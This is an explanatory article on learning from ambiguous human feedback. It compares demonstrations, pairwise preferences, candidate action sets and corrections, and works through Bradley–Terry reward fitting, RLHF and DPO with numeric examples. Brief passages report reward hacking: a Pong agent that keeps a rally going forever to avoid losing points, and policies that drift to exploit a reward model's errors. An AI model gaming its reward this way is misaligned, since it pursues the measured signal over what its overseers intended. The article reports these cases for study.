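# Learning from ambiguous human feedback: pairwise preferences, candidate action sets and how they compare with demonstrations

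## Teachers, students and the forms that feedback takes

Learning from human feedback is a family of machine-learning methods in which a person guides an agent, such as a robot or a language model, by showing it what to do or by judging what it has done. Engineers use these methods for tasks that are easier to judge than to specify, such as giving a helpful answer or carrying a tray considerately across a crowded room. Nobody can write an exact formula for doing these things well, but most people can choose between two attempts. Their guidance is often ambiguous. A person may prefer one attempt without giving a reason, name several acceptable actions, or indicate how to improve an action without saying by how much to change it.

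The teacher is the person who gives guidance, and the student is the agent that learns from it. In experiments, a short program with access to the true goal often takes the person's place. Some researchers avoid these terms. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, prefer "expert" because "teacher" and "student" also name the two neural networks in knowledge distillation, a technique for training one network to reproduce another's outputs.

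### Situations, actions and rewards

The student acts in steps. At each step it is in some situation (or "state") and takes an action, which leads to a new situation, sometimes partly by chance. A robot arm's situation might be the angles of its joints and the position of the object in its gripper. A language model's situation is the prompt plus the text it has produced so far, and its action is the next word or piece of a word. A policy is the student's rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each action in each situation. Following a policy from start to finish produces a trajectory, a sequence of situations and actions. A segment is a short stretch of a trajectory.

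A reward function scores how good each step is, and the sum of these scores is the trajectory's total score. The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which assumes that the next situation depends only on the present situation and action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the reward function, and the student searches by trial and error for a policy that earns a high total score.

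Programmers leave things out of reward functions. *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* (Anand, Nwagwu et al., 2026) describes a robot arm that delivers a block to a bin by the shortest path and may hit a glass bowl on the way, because its reward function covers the delivery but not the bowl. The person watching knows what is missing, and the robot, as the student, has to learn it from her feedback.

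A student can learn from a teacher's feedback by copying the teacher's actions, or by inferring a reward function that would explain the feedback and then looking for a policy that scores well under it. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe this as the difference between learning how an expert solves a task and learning why the expert behaves that way. A student that infers the reward correctly may still act sensibly after its surroundings change and copied actions no longer fit.

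### Four forms of feedback

In a **demonstration**, the teacher performs the task or supplies the exact action to take, as when a parent ties a shoelace while a child watches. The student receives pairs of situations and actions. A film of an expert at work is less informative because it may show only the situations, leaving the student to guess which actions produced them. Demonstrations also include cases where the teacher briefly takes the controls when the student goes wrong, which roboticists call interventions or absolute corrections.

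A **pairwise preference** is a judgement that one of two behaviours is better, with no indication of how much better or why. An optician collects pairwise preferences by flipping between two lenses and asking which is clearer. With language models, the teacher typically reads two answers to the same prompt and picks one. Some researchers also let the teacher judge the two behaviours equal, as Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) do in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*.

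A **candidate action set** is a list of actions of which the teacher says at least one, or every one, is right. Someone giving directions says that every one is right with "take the second or third street on the left, both go to the station", but only that at least one is right with "it's the second or the third street, I forget which". Anand and colleagues collect approvals that fit the "every one" reading, since the robot proposes several actions and the person marks each as acceptable or unacceptable. The teacher can also be software. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (2026) includes the example of a mathematical solver that returns several feasible solutions in a single call, each of which supplies a candidate action for the same situation.

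A **relative correction** gives the direction in which an action should change but not how far, as when a friend watching someone hang a picture says "a bit to the left". *From Action Labels to Sets* (Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an arrow of length one in the space of actions. If the robot's action was a and the arrow is h, the simplest reading is that the teacher would prefer a + eh, where e is a small step size chosen by the engineer. Li and colleagues instead use the correction to define a desired action set, the region of actions consistent with it. They also count an action as optimal whenever the teacher sees no reason to correct it. Several actions can therefore be optimal in the same situation, even if they are far apart. For example, a robot might go round a chair on either side, but the average of the two paths goes through the chair.

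The survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) classifies feedback by whether it tells the student how well it did or how to do better, and by whether it is absolute or relative to some other behaviour. Pairwise preferences are relative judgements of how well the student did, while relative corrections and interventions both concern how to do better. Candidate action sets fit this classification less well because they specify actions, as a demonstration does, but leave open which one to take.

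The forms also differ in what the teacher needs before giving feedback. A comparison requires two behaviours and a correction requires one, but a teacher can give a demonstration before the student has done anything.

### Three things called ambiguity

Researchers use "ambiguous" to describe several different problems with feedback. It helps to distinguish three of them, because a remedy for one may not fix another.

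Even a clear and correct answer can fit several goals. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give the example of a robot crossing a room with a rug on the floor. The teacher is shown a path over the rug and a path round it, and chooses the second. Both paths end at the destination, so the student learns something about the rug but nothing about whether the destination matters. A different question would help here, but sometimes no number of comparisons is enough. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) contains a proof that, in some environments, two reward functions with different best policies produce exactly the same preferences, even from a teacher who always favours the segment with the higher total reward.

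A teacher may be unsure which of two behaviours is better, either because they are nearly alike or because one is faster and the other tidier, and the teacher cannot say which matters more. This uncertainty is separate from the student's lack of knowledge. *Knowledge- and ambiguity-aware robot learning from corrective and evaluative feedback* (Celemin and Kober, 2023) describes a robot that estimates both its lack of knowledge and the ambiguity of the demonstrations, and uses the estimates to decide when to ask for help.

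Some labels are wrong because the teacher preferred the first behaviour but pressed the button for the second, or overlooked a collision. Experimenters can simulate these mistakes separately from a teacher's doubt. The scripted teachers in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) make mistakes by flipping a label with a fixed probability. To imitate doubt, they give a soft, undecided label to behaviour that scores close to the threshold between good and bad.

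When teachers have no way to express doubt, their feedback can produce wrong labels. In the ranking format of Anand and colleagues, a person who finds two actions equally safe picks one at random, and the robot then records the other as unacceptable.

Disagreement between teachers is harder to classify. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, separates label noise, where annotators err or disagree, from preference ambiguity, where several outputs are valid for users with different intentions. For example, one reader may want a detailed answer that another finds too long. They have different goals, so neither is mistaken, and both may be certain of their preference. A student that treats one of their judgments as an error will misjudge what that person wants.

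### A common formula

Jeon and colleagues proposed a single description for many kinds of feedback. They treat whatever the teacher does as a choice from a set of options, each of which stands for some behaviour of the student, and they assume that the teacher tends to choose options that stand for high-reward behaviour. The probability that the teacher picks option c is proportional to exp(β × r(c)), where r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that c stands for. Written out in full:

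P(c) = exp(β × r(c)) / [sum of exp(β × r(c′)) over every option c′]

To use the formula, an engineer has to decide what the teacher's options were and what each one stands for. In a pairwise preference this is easy, since the options are the two behaviours shown. In a demonstration the options are all the trajectories the teacher could have performed, although nobody lists them. When a person pushes a robot arm, the options are all the pushes she could have given, and each stands for the robot's planned path as altered by that push. The formula also covers switching a robot off. The options are switching it off, which stands for the robot staying still for the rest of the time, and doing nothing, which stands for letting it carry on.

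Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that an unlisted set of options carries a risk. If the engineer assumes options that the teacher never considered, or omits some that she did, the student may draw the wrong conclusion from a good choice. Another complication arises when outcomes depend partly on chance, because a person cannot then choose a whole trajectory in advance. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) therefore applies the formula to demonstrations one action at a time, scoring each action by the reward it is expected to lead to.

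The rationality parameter β describes how reliably the teacher picks the better option. When β is zero, she chooses at random and the student learns nothing. As β grows very large, she always picks the best option, and the formula becomes a set of inequalities in which the chosen behaviour has at least as much reward as every alternative. In between, she errs mostly when the options have similar rewards. With only two options, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons.

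Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential form as the distribution that assumes the least about a person beyond how far her choices fall short of the best option on average. A larger average shortfall means a smaller β.

β is not a fixed trait of a person. Ghosal and colleagues point out that demonstrating a task can be much harder than answering a comparison, so the same teacher may deserve a lower β for her demonstrations. Its size also depends on the units of reward. If an engineer switches from minutes to seconds, every reward becomes 60 times larger, and β must shrink by the same factor to describe the same person.

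The formula does not separate the teacher's uncertainty from her mistakes, because it represents both with one number. In its basic form, it also requires her to choose even when she cannot tell which option is better. It treats errors as random, but some are systematic. For example, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists the tendency to find longer answers more helpful, and an annotator with that habit may be very consistent.

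### A robot carrying a cup

To compare these forms of feedback, suppose a robot has to carry a full cup from the kitchen to a desk by one of three routes. The teacher's cost for a route is the number of minutes it takes plus w times the expected number of spills, so w is the delay, in minutes, that she would accept to avoid one spill. The reward is the negative of the cost. The robot knows each route's time and expected number of spills, but not w.

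| Route | Minutes | Expected spills | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.3 | 2 + 0.3w |
| B | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 0.1 | 3 + 0.1w |

Route A is cheapest when w is below 5, C when w is between 5 and 10, and B when w is above 10. Suppose first that the teacher makes no errors.

If she demonstrates B, B must cost less than both other routes. It costs less than A when w is above 6.67 (4 < 2 + 0.3w) and less than C when w is above 10 (4 < 3 + 0.1w). Both conditions have to hold, so the robot can conclude that w is above 10.

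If she says only "B is better than A", the robot learns that w is above 6.67 but gets no comparison between B and C. At w = 8, for example, she would give this answer even though her favourite route is C.

If she says "the best route is B or C", she rules out only A. C beats A when 3 + 0.1w < 2 + 0.3w, which means w is above 5. The relative correction "more carefully than that", given after the robot has taken A, leads to the same conclusion, because some more careful route beats A exactly when w is above 5.

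Now suppose the teacher makes errors and w = 12, so that A costs 5.6, B costs 4 and C costs 4.2. With β = 1, she demonstrates B about 49% of the time, C about 41% and A about 10%. In pairwise comparisons, she picks B over A about 83% of the time, but B over C only 55% of the time, because B and C differ in cost by only 0.2. With β = 5, she demonstrates B about 73% of the time and almost never A. A robot that sees her demonstrate B can no longer rule out values of w below 10, only treat them as less likely.

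In this example, with an error-free teacher, the demonstration narrowed w the most, followed by the comparison and then the candidate set. The order can differ in other cases. If the teacher had compared B with C instead of with A, her answer would have put w above 10, exactly as the demonstration did. If she had meant that B and C were tied for best, her two-item list would have fixed w at exactly 10, narrowing it more than any demonstration could. Teacher errors can also change the order. In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when the teacher's β was low.

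## Why teachers give imprecise guidance

Demonstrating route B gave the cup-carrying robot more information than saying "B is better than A", but teachers have reasons to give less precise guidance. Some cannot perform the task themselves, or cannot demonstrate it with the controls available. Others have no single best action in mind, want to save effort, or cannot tell the options apart.

### Judging without being able to perform

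Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, taught Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do double backflips by watching pairs of short clips and picking the better one. The robot could do the trick after three rounds of 100 comparisons. Demonstrating it would have required setting the force at every joint dozens of times a second, and programming it would have required a reward function that keeps track of rotations. The experiment shows that the teachers could manage without a demonstration, but not that a demonstration would have failed, since nobody tried one.

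Other teachers know the right movement but lack the controls to produce it. The most direct way to demonstrate with a robot arm is to take hold of it and move it, which roboticists call kinesthetic teaching. According to *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026), this requires safe access to the robot, a control mode in which the arm gives way when pushed, and a person who can comfortably move it. Otherwise, the teacher has to use a remote device. In *How to Train Your Robots?* (2025), 12 students of computer science or engineering practised with several interfaces until they felt ready to demonstrate. They needed less practice when moving the arm by hand than when steering it with a virtual-reality controller or a spacemouse, a knob that moves in three dimensions (p = 0.038). Half of them considered themselves experts in training robots, so not knowing the task probably doesn't fully explain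 the difference.

Suppose, for example, that a two-armed robot has to fold a towel, and the teacher's joystick drives one arm at a time. She can specify the left arm's motion exactly, but her guidance fits every combined action that includes that motion, whatever the right arm does.

Teachers also struggle to time their corrections. *Sequentially Teaching Sequential Tasks (ST)^2* (2025) compared teaching a robot a long task all in one piece with teaching it in separate stages. The one-piece method let people correct just part of the movement, but non-experts struggled to start and stop at the right moments and kept correcting until the task ended. Five users mentioned this in their comments. A learner that assumes every corrected step was wrong will then learn from parts of the movement that the teacher had no objection to.

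### More than one acceptable action

A correction can also be imprecise because the teacher is only trying to get the robot out of trouble. Someone who grabs an arm that is about to knock over a vase moves it somewhere acceptable from where it is, and the resulting path may not be the one she would have chosen at the start. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) made this assumption in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, working with 876 corrections from 120 people. They treated each correction as a comparison in which the corrected movement was better than what the robot had planned to do next, but not necessarily the best available.

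Scores learned from these comparisons were particularly effective for inferring the person's goal. When the researchers added information about the moments before each correction, the scores also worked well for people whose data they had left out of training. This supports the cautious reading of corrections, but only indirectly, because nobody can observe how a person privately ranks the alternatives. A teacher's inaction also needs cautious reading, since letting the robot carry on may mean that its behaviour is tolerable, and people sometimes let it continue when it is failing or interrupt it when it is succeeding.

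Asking a teacher for an exact answer when she has no favourite can make her guidance less accurate. Anand and colleagues' ranking format, for example, led to random picks between equally safe actions. Labelling instructions can have a similar effect. Kim and colleagues let their labellers call two clips equal, but told them to settle near-ties between walking robots by the distance covered. This makes the labels more consistent, but the student then learns to value distance even when the labeller would have had no preference.

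### Is comparing less work?

Kim and colleagues describe relative judgements as easy to provide, which many researchers give as a reason for using them, but their own records are mixed. Most of their datasets took at most ten minutes of human time, or up to six seconds per comparison for a set of 100. Some of these sets contained 500 comparisons, which would leave at most 1.2 seconds for each. A single clip lasted three seconds, so the ten-minute figure must be rough. Other sets took between one and two hours, including some with only 100 comparisons, or at least 36 seconds per comparison.

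The labellers also needed expertise. Kim and colleagues did the labelling themselves because they expected crowd workers' answers to be noisy, and they note that training labellers takes substantial effort.

Demonstrating a task can take little effort. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), participants moved a robot arm by hand to teach it to carry a mug of coffee, and generally reported a low workload. They had no time pressure and no explicit feedback on their performance, so the same job might feel harder in a factory. Corrections can be more work. Users in *Sequentially Teaching Sequential Tasks (ST)^2* found teaching a task all at once more demanding on their time than teaching it in stages (p = 0.03), because they spent so long correcting the result.

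None of these studies timed the same people comparing and demonstrating on the same task, so the claim that comparing is easier rests mainly on the fact that pressing a button takes no physical skill. That is a good argument for a single answer, but a teacher's total effort also depends on how many answers the student needs. A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information. All 300 answers used to teach the double backflip, even with the option to call a pair equal, would fit in less than a line of text. A short demonstration records hundreds of actions, although many of them add little new information.

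The best form of feedback may also change as teaching goes on. Celemin and Kober let teachers mix corrective demonstrations with judgements of how well the robot was doing, and treated the absence of a correction as mild approval. In their user study, the method improved the teaching experience and made better use of the data.

### Options that look alike

Even a willing and skilled teacher will give poor answers if she cannot see a difference between the options. Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) tested this on themselves in *S-EPOA*. They watched pairs of 1.5-second clips of simulated robots and chose the clip that better met a written objective, such as running as fast as possible. They checked each choice against the clips' returns, the total reward the simulator gave each clip. They labelled 60 pairs at each of several sizes of return difference.

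As the difference shrank, the labellers' choices matched the true ordering less often. Mu and colleagues plot the match rates but don't give the numbers. With 60 answers at each point, a rate of 75% would have a margin of error of about ±11 percentage points, so the downward trend is more trustworthy than any single value. The labellers were an unusual sample because they knew the tasks well and knew what they expected to find.

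Labellers were told to judge the walking robot first on whether it was upright and then on its speed, much as the simulator's reward does. Their errors therefore probably came from the similarity of the behaviours they compared, rather than from a difference in goals. Mu and colleagues use the result, which the Bradley–Terry model would also predict, to argue for asking about clearly distinct behaviours.

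Two clips can also look alike even when their returns differ greatly. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a football so small on the screen that the teacher may overlook it. They argue that errors cluster on particular kinds of pairs, but their experiments used simulated teachers, so the results do not show how often people make such errors.

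### When people contradict the reward

*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports human preferences for Adroit, a simulated robot hand that has to turn a pen to a target position. The preferences contradicted the task's reward in 60% of cases in one dataset, pen-human, and in 55% in another, pen-cloned. Yang and colleagues call the labels exceptionally noisy. Similarity between options can make a labeller guess, but it should not lead her to contradict the reward in more than half of cases.

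Noise alone does not easily explain why a labeller would contradict the reward on more than half of pairs. A labeller who wants exactly what the reward measures but sometimes makes mistakes would, at worst, guess every time and contradict the reward on half of them. If she contradicts it more often than that on average, she must be following something that conflicts with the reward.

The samples are too small to show that this happened. Yang and colleagues report 100 pairs for the pen data. Labelling 100 pairs by coin toss would typically produce 45 to 55 contradictions, so 55 is unremarkable. A count of 60 or more, or 40 or fewer, would occur about 6% of the time. The safe conclusion is that these labels have little relation to the task reward, whereas attentive people who shared its criterion would be expected to produce labels that matched it much more closely.

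One possible explanation is that the labellers judged by something else. They might have preferred a hand that kept a firm grip to one that briefly brought the pen closer to its target and then dropped it. Kim and colleagues, whom Yang and colleagues credit with the pen labels, found that human labels in their other tasks often disagreed with the reward for this kind of reason. In one pair, the reward was higher for a four-legged robot that was nearer the goal, but the human chose the other because the first had flipped onto its back. In another, the reward did not account for a fall. The labellers were following instructions to mark down a fallen robot even if it was closer to the goal. Kim and colleagues' paper does not describe the pen labels, so it does not show what the labellers were told to look for in that task.

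Those disagreements were not random. In the maze tasks, Kim and colleagues' method scored 49.4 on average when trained on human labels and 50.0 when trained on labels computed from the task reward, on a scale where 100 is expert performance. In the walking and hopping tasks, the scores were 83.7 and 80.1. The task reward determined the scores in both cases, so students trained on labels that often contradicted it still did well by it. A simpler reward model scored 62.4 with human labels and 79.6 with computed labels in walking and hopping, so the same human labels can look noisy or informative depending on the model that learns from them.

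The training results for the pen are harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues' method scored 70.2 and 89.0 on the two datasets. The labels may have been useful, or the scores may be due mostly to the many unlabelled recordings the method also learned from. A clerical error is possible too, although there is no evidence of one. The label 1 means that the second clip is better in Kim and colleagues' notation, but that the first is better in Yang and colleagues'. Mixing up the two would turn a contradiction rate of 40% into 60%.

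### How far people agree about language-model answers

Having two people label the same pen clips would help separate these explanations. If they agreed with each other but contradicted the reward, they would probably share a criterion that the reward leaves out. Researchers often measure agreement this way when they collect judgements of language-model answers, where there is no true reward to check against.

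In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so the experts covered about 43% of the distance between chance and perfect agreement (a kappa of about 0.43).

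Corrected for chance, agreement in *SocialArena* (2026) was almost the same as for the research reports, even though all three annotators gave the same answer in only 39.2% of cases. They had four labels to choose from, so random guessing would have produced unanimity just 6.25% of the time. The reported pattern implies that two annotators agreed about 57% of the time, against 25% by chance, which is 0.42 of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Other studies report raw figures that are harder to place on this scale. In *TaP* (2025), agreement approached 80% on a sample of 300 prompts with ties allowed. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people judged each conversation turn, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the items.

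People disagree more on some items than on others. For the research reports, agreement was higher on law and regulation (kappa 0.50) than on the arts (0.35). *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* also found that a language model judge matched the people's most common verdict better on items where they agreed. Some answers seem to be harder to judge, or more a matter of taste. If the disagreements came from lapses of attention, they would fall more or less at random, and there would be no reason for a program to do worse on the same items.

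People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons of language-model answers after three days and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of them. They did so in 34 of the 46 comparisons (73.9%) where they had first called one answer much better and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it slightly better, but this difference could be due to chance. The overall rate is about as low as the agreement between different experts on research reports, though the tasks differ. When two annotators choose different answers, that alone is not enough to conclude that they want different things.

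## Turning comparisons into a trained student

A teacher's comparisons do not specify what the student should do next. An engineer can use them to infer a reward function and train the student on it, or use them to adjust the student's policy directly. Language-model developers have used both methods.

### Fitting a reward to the answers

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used a learned reward to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari video games. Their system repeated five steps, running them side by side so that the student could keep practising while the teacher answered:

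1. The student acts, and the system records its trajectories.
2. The system cuts pairs of segments from them, each lasting one or two seconds, and shows them to a person as short films.
3. The person picks the better segment, calls them equal, or says that she cannot compare them, in which case the system drops the pair.
4. The system fits a reward model to all the answers so far.
5. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to earn more of the predicted reward.

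The fitting step uses the Bradley–Terry model. A segment's score R is the sum of the rewards that the reward model predicts for its steps. With β = 1, the predicted probability that the teacher prefers segment 1 to segment 2 is:

P = 1 / [1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂))]

The cross-entropy loss for each answer is −log of the probability the model assigned to the option she picked. The lower that probability, the higher the loss. A tie counts as half an answer for each option. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to minimize the total loss.

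In the cup example, the only unknown is w, how many minutes of delay the teacher would accept to avoid one spill. If w = 8, route A costs 4.4 and route B costs 4, so the model predicts she will prefer B with probability 0.60. If w = 20, A costs 8 and the probability rises to 0.98. If she picks B, the loss is 0.51 under w = 8 and 0.02 under w = 20. The loss keeps shrinking as w grows, so training on this answer alone would push the estimate of w up without limit.

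Answers that favor A keep the estimate of w from growing too large. If the teacher compared these two routes 100 times and picked B in 60 of them, the average loss would be 0.67 for w = 8 and 1.62 for w = 20, and the best fit would be very close to 8. The student learns the size of the difference between the routes from how often the teacher errs. A teacher who never erred would pick B every time, and her answers would establish only that w is above 6.67.

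The Bradley–Terry model also predicts that people almost never err when one option is far better, but they sometimes press the wrong button on easy pairs. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers were random, which gives even a far worse option at least a 5% chance of being picked. One wrong answer then adds at most about 3.0 (−log 0.05) to the loss. They also averaged several reward models, each fitted to a different random resampling of the answers.

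With 700 answers, students came close to matching students trained on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks. In seven Atari games, students trained with 5,500 human answers matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning in some games, but never got past the first level of Qbert. Contractors typically took three to five seconds per answer. The answers covered less than 1% of the student's experience, so the reward model had to estimate the reward for the rest.

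In the robotics tasks, human answers were usually 50% to 100% as efficient as answers from a script with access to the true reward. Human answers did better than the script's for Ant, a four-legged robot, apparently because the researchers had told people to prefer an upright robot. Each human result came from a single training run, so small differences between people and the script don't mean much.

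The timing of the questions also mattered. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the answers at the start, some students learned to exploit what the reward model had missed. In Pong, a student sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept the same rally going indefinitely. Early clips show only what an untrained student does, so as its behaviour changes, it reaches situations where nobody has checked the reward model's predictions.

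### Which step mattered?

An answer about a segment does not identify which step made it better or worse. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

Because R sums the predicted rewards of all the steps in a segment, each answer pushes up every step of the preferred segment by the same amount, in proportion to 1 − P, and pushes down every step of the other segment equally. Suppose a robot spills the cup at step 30 of a 50-step segment, and the teacher prefers a segment without a spill. Her answer pushes down the predicted rewards of the 49 harmless steps as much as that of the spill. The reward model can learn that those steps are harmless only if similar steps appear in segments she prefers.

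Shorter segments narrow the search, but each answer then covers less behaviour. When Christiano and colleagues compared single frames instead of clips in the robotics tasks, they found they would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results. Longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame. People needed some time just to understand a short clip, while for longer clips the judging time grew roughly in proportion to length. The researchers chose the shortest length at which this proportional growth had begun, which is a reasonable way to save the teacher's time.

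One wrong date can make a language model's otherwise good answer lose a comparison, and the label then counts against the whole text, which may be hundreds of words long.

### Whole trajectories or single actions

A teacher can avoid much of this problem by comparing two actions in the same situation. In *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024) calculated how many comparisons are enough to guarantee a nearly optimal policy. That number grows exponentially with the largest total reward a trajectory can earn if the teacher compares whole trajectories, and with the largest optimal advantage if the teacher compares single actions. An action's optimal advantage is how much total reward the student would lose by taking that action instead of the best one and then acting perfectly.

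The exponential comes from the shape of the Bradley–Terry curve, which is steep when two options are close and almost flat when one is far better. If the difference in reward is 0.4, raising it by 0.1 makes the teacher about 2.4 percentage points more likely to choose the better option. At a difference of 4 the increase is about 0.17 points, and at a difference of 10 it is about 0.0004 points. The student would need a huge number of answers to measure a difference that large.

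Suppose a robot delivers a cup in 100 steps and can earn up to one point at each step. Two trajectories can differ by as much as 100 points, but a single wrong turn may lose only two, because the robot can turn back. Comparing actions therefore keeps the teacher on the steep part of the preference curve, where the probability of choosing the better option is most sensitive to the difference in points. This benefit disappears if one action can ruin the whole delivery, such as dropping the cup at the first step.

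The result depends on the strong assumptions that teachers answer according to the Bradley–Terry model and that the reward (or, for actions, the advantage) is a weighted sum of known features, so only the weights have to be learned. When comparing actions, the teacher also has to judge each one as if the student would act perfectly afterwards, which is hard to do while watching a beginner. The number for actions applies to each time step separately, so a 100-step task needs 100 times as many answers. Both numbers are guaranteed to be enough, but a student learning from trajectories may need fewer answers in practice.

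Asking the teacher everything in advance can work if the questions already cover what the student will later do. Zhan and colleagues' method collects all its trajectories before asking the teacher anything, and these are chosen to be varied and to cover the known features. This seems to conflict with the Pong result, but the early clips in that experiment came from an untrained student.

### What more comparisons buy

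Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, measured how much a language model's answers improve as the number of comparisons grows. A reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for the teacher. Smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, learned from its labels for 600 to 300,000 pairs of answers. The researchers then used each small model to choose among up to 8,192 answers to a new prompt, and scored the choice with the large model.

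The improvement grew very slowly, roughly in line with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. By this formula, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons brings about four-fifths as much improvement as going from 600 to 6,000, but takes 50 times as many extra labels. For the smallest model, a √log M curve explained 99.2% of the variation in the results. A log M curve explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain, but growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse.

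Aouad and colleagues explain the pattern as a selection problem. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so the most the student can learn is which of those is best. If quality follows a bell curve, each further tenfold increase in the number of answers improves the best one by less. The best of 10 random answers is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5 and the best of 1,000 about 3.2.

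They also found that performance is limited by how far the student moves from its original behaviour. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the trained student's answers. A student that barely moves cannot make use of many comparisons, but if it moves too far it starts to exploit the reward model's mistakes, and its real quality can fall. The theory suggests that the permitted divergence should grow with log M.

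In the test of noisy labels, each label was drawn at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, which reversed 33.6% of them. The √log M curve still fitted well, accounting for 94.7% to 96.3% of the variation, compared with 97.0% to 99.2% for clean labels. Noise therefore left the shape of the growth roughly unchanged, although the fits do not show that noisy labels are as valuable as clean ones.

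The experiment used no human teachers and did not train a policy on the learned rewards. The researchers used the large model's scores to find the point where each small model helped most. A developer who has only human comparisons cannot see that point directly, so the results are somewhat optimistic. Slow growth also does not mean that the student eventually learns everything, because some differences between rewards never show up in comparisons.

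### Training the policy directly

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a language model can learn from comparisons without a separate reward model or any reinforcement learning. Their method, usually called DPO, starts from the goal that developers already used with learned rewards. The policy π should earn a high average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, which is normally the model before preference training. The penalty is τ times the KL divergence between them. (DPO papers write β for τ, but β already stands for the teacher's rationality here.)

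If the reward r(y) of every answer y were known, the best policy under this goal would be:

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / τ) / Z

Z is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, which makes the probabilities add up to one. It is very expensive to estimate. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(y) = τ × log[π(y) / π_ref(y)] + τ × log Z

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both answers belong to the same prompt and have the same Z, so it cancels out. If y₁ is the preferred answer and y₂ the rejected one, the probability of the teacher's choice is a logistic function of this difference:

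D = τ × log[π(y₁) / π_ref(y₁)] − τ × log[π(y₂) / π_ref(y₂)]

The loss is −log of that probability, or log(1 + exp(−D)). This is the same cross-entropy loss as before, with the policy in place of the reward model. Training makes y₁ more likely relative to y₂, with larger changes for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to six billion parameters. DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than a standard reinforcement-learning method did, and it matched or improved on existing methods in summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

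The derivation assumes that the policy can give any probability to any answer, but a real network has too few parameters to adjust each answer's probability separately. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) argues that DPO in effect looks for the reward closest to the true one among those the network can express. If the network cannot express the true reward, the resulting policy is unreliable and the equivalence with reinforcement learning no longer holds.

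The DPO loss compares ratios of each answer's probability after training to its probability before, so a student can have low loss and still give the worse answer more often. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) distinguishes these ratios from raw probabilities. Suppose training raises a preferred answer from 1% to 2% and lowers a rejected one from 50% to 40%. DPO counts the pair as correctly ordered because the preferred answer's ratio is 2 and the rejected answer's is 0.8, but the student still gives the rejected answer 20 times as often.

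*Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) takes a similarly direct route for tasks with many steps, such as robot control. It assumes that teachers judge a segment by regret, meaning how far its actions fall short of the best ones available. For example, a robot may not yet have reached the desk in either of two segments, but be heading the right way in one. If the reward is only for arriving, both segments have the same total reward, but the one heading the right way has less regret.

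Regret over a segment is the negative sum of its actions' advantages, the quantity Zhan and colleagues used for single actions. When reinforcement learning also rewards randomness in the policy, an action's log-probability under the best policy can replace its advantage. A segment's score is then the sum of its actions' log-probabilities, and training needs only a supervised loss. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) also gives computational difficulty as a practical reason to avoid the reinforcement-learning stage.

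### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

DPO's loss depends only on the difference D, so it can fall even when both answers become less likely. Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred and rejected answers to a prompt a probability of 0.30 each, and τ = 1. The table shows two possible results of training.

| Policy | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | All other answers | Loss |
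|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Result 1 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Result 2 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.22 |

In both results, the preferred answer is four times as likely as the rejected one, so the loss is the same. In result 2, however, the student gives the preferred answer less often than before, and three-quarters of its answers are ones the teacher has not judged. The loss sets no lower limit on the preferred answer's probability. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) points out that the policies with the lowest possible DPO loss include some that give preferred answers a probability of almost zero.

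Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this fall in the preferred answer's probability "likelihood displacement". They produced it in three small language models with a single prompt and one-word answers. They first trained each model to give the preferred word, then used DPO to train it to prefer that word over another. In every case they report, the preferred word's probability dropped by at least 0.21 at some point in training.

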